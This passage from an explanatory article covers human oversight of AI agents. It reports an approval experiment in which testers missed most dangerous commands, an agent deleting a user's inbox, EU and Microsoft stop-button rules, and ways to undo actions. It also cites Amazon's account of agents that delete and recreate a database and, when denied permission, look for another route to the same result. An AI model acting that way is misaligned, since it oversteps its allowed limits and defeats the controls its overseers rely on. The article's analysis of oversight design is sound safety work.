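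Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the company replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the company was measuring, and approving the command had no real effect.

| | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| Testers overall | 13.6% |
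| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 89% |

People got worse at catching dangerous commands with repetition, but they were already missing about five in six near the start. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check beats manual approval, but the gap is too large to dismiss for either reason.

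The experiment suggests that using both checks would be little better than using the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also hard for people to spot.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task.

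Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, with almost no checks. The developers of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system had worried that false alarms might lead pilots to turn it off.

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, gave a similar account of approval in a 2026 interview with The Register, as reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He said that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to a hospital nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less careful after weeks of false ones.

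Brandwine argued from experience, without measurements, but Anthropic's experiment supports the same conclusion. Amazon's alternative is to limit each agent's privileges in advance and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the result. This responsibility gives people a reason to choose the limits carefully, but it does not stop an agent that is already deleting something.

Brandwine described agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, decide to delete and recreate it. If told only that it lacks permission, the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got much better results by also explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service. A deny rule that names one command may therefore need to cover others with the same effect.

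### What the EU and Microsoft ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

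The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that tidies one person's inbox would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not have covered Yue's case.

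A stop function that must leave the system in a "safe state" is harder to build than a button that cuts the power. Yue's agent could have stopped safely at any moment. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database could leave some records in each place, and staff might then work from incomplete records. Such an agent should finish or undo its current step before it stops, which adds to the system lag.

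Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that businesses should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

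These two proposals work best together. Training a model to accept a stop order helps only if the order reaches the model and the model interprets it correctly. A control that lets a person halt the program directly, as Yue eventually did at the Mac mini, does not depend on either.

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has argued that AI safety cannot rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, 2026, *'Get the foundation right'*). He is right about fast actions, because the brake comes too late. But a working brake would have saved much of Yue's inbox, and it would be easy to provide.

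Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action, saying this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. The company sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its experiment supports the argument. Article 14 does not require approval of every action.

### Approving an action or undoing it afterwards

Undoing has a major advantage over approval, because a person can usually judge damage more easily than a proposed command. It also removes most of the time pressure. But it works only for some actions:

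| Action | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|
| Editing a file with a version history | Restoring the earlier version |
| Moving an email to the trash | Restoring it before the mail service deletes it for good |
| Overwriting work that is not in the version history | A separate backup, if there is one |
| Publishing a password | Changing the password, though someone may already have used it |
| Emailing a customer | Nothing can unsend it once the customer has read it |

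Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. But if such actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain jobs, though, so an agent that answers customers' emails would take many more of them than one that edits code.

An agent could sensibly run reversible actions without approval and ask only before irreversible ones, which would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions. People could give each request more attention, but the testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that reducing the number of requests is not enough. Each request should also describe the action's consequence, because "Send this message to 400 customers" is much easier to judge than a line of code. For messages and payments, a short veto window before the action takes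 effect would give the user another chance to catch a mistake.

An action that is reversible in principle can still be impossible to undo if the agent damages the records a person needs to reverse it. Codex's sandbox guards against this by making the version history read-only, and OpenAI recommends giving the agent read-only access to folders that have no version history. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

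Someone also has to notice the damage while it can still be repaired. Yue was watching her phone, but a user who leaves an agent running overnight might not miss a deleted file for months. Even then, it may be unclear whether the agent or a person deleted it. Amazon gives each agent its own identity in the activity logs, so staff can tell the agent's changes from those of the employee it was working for.
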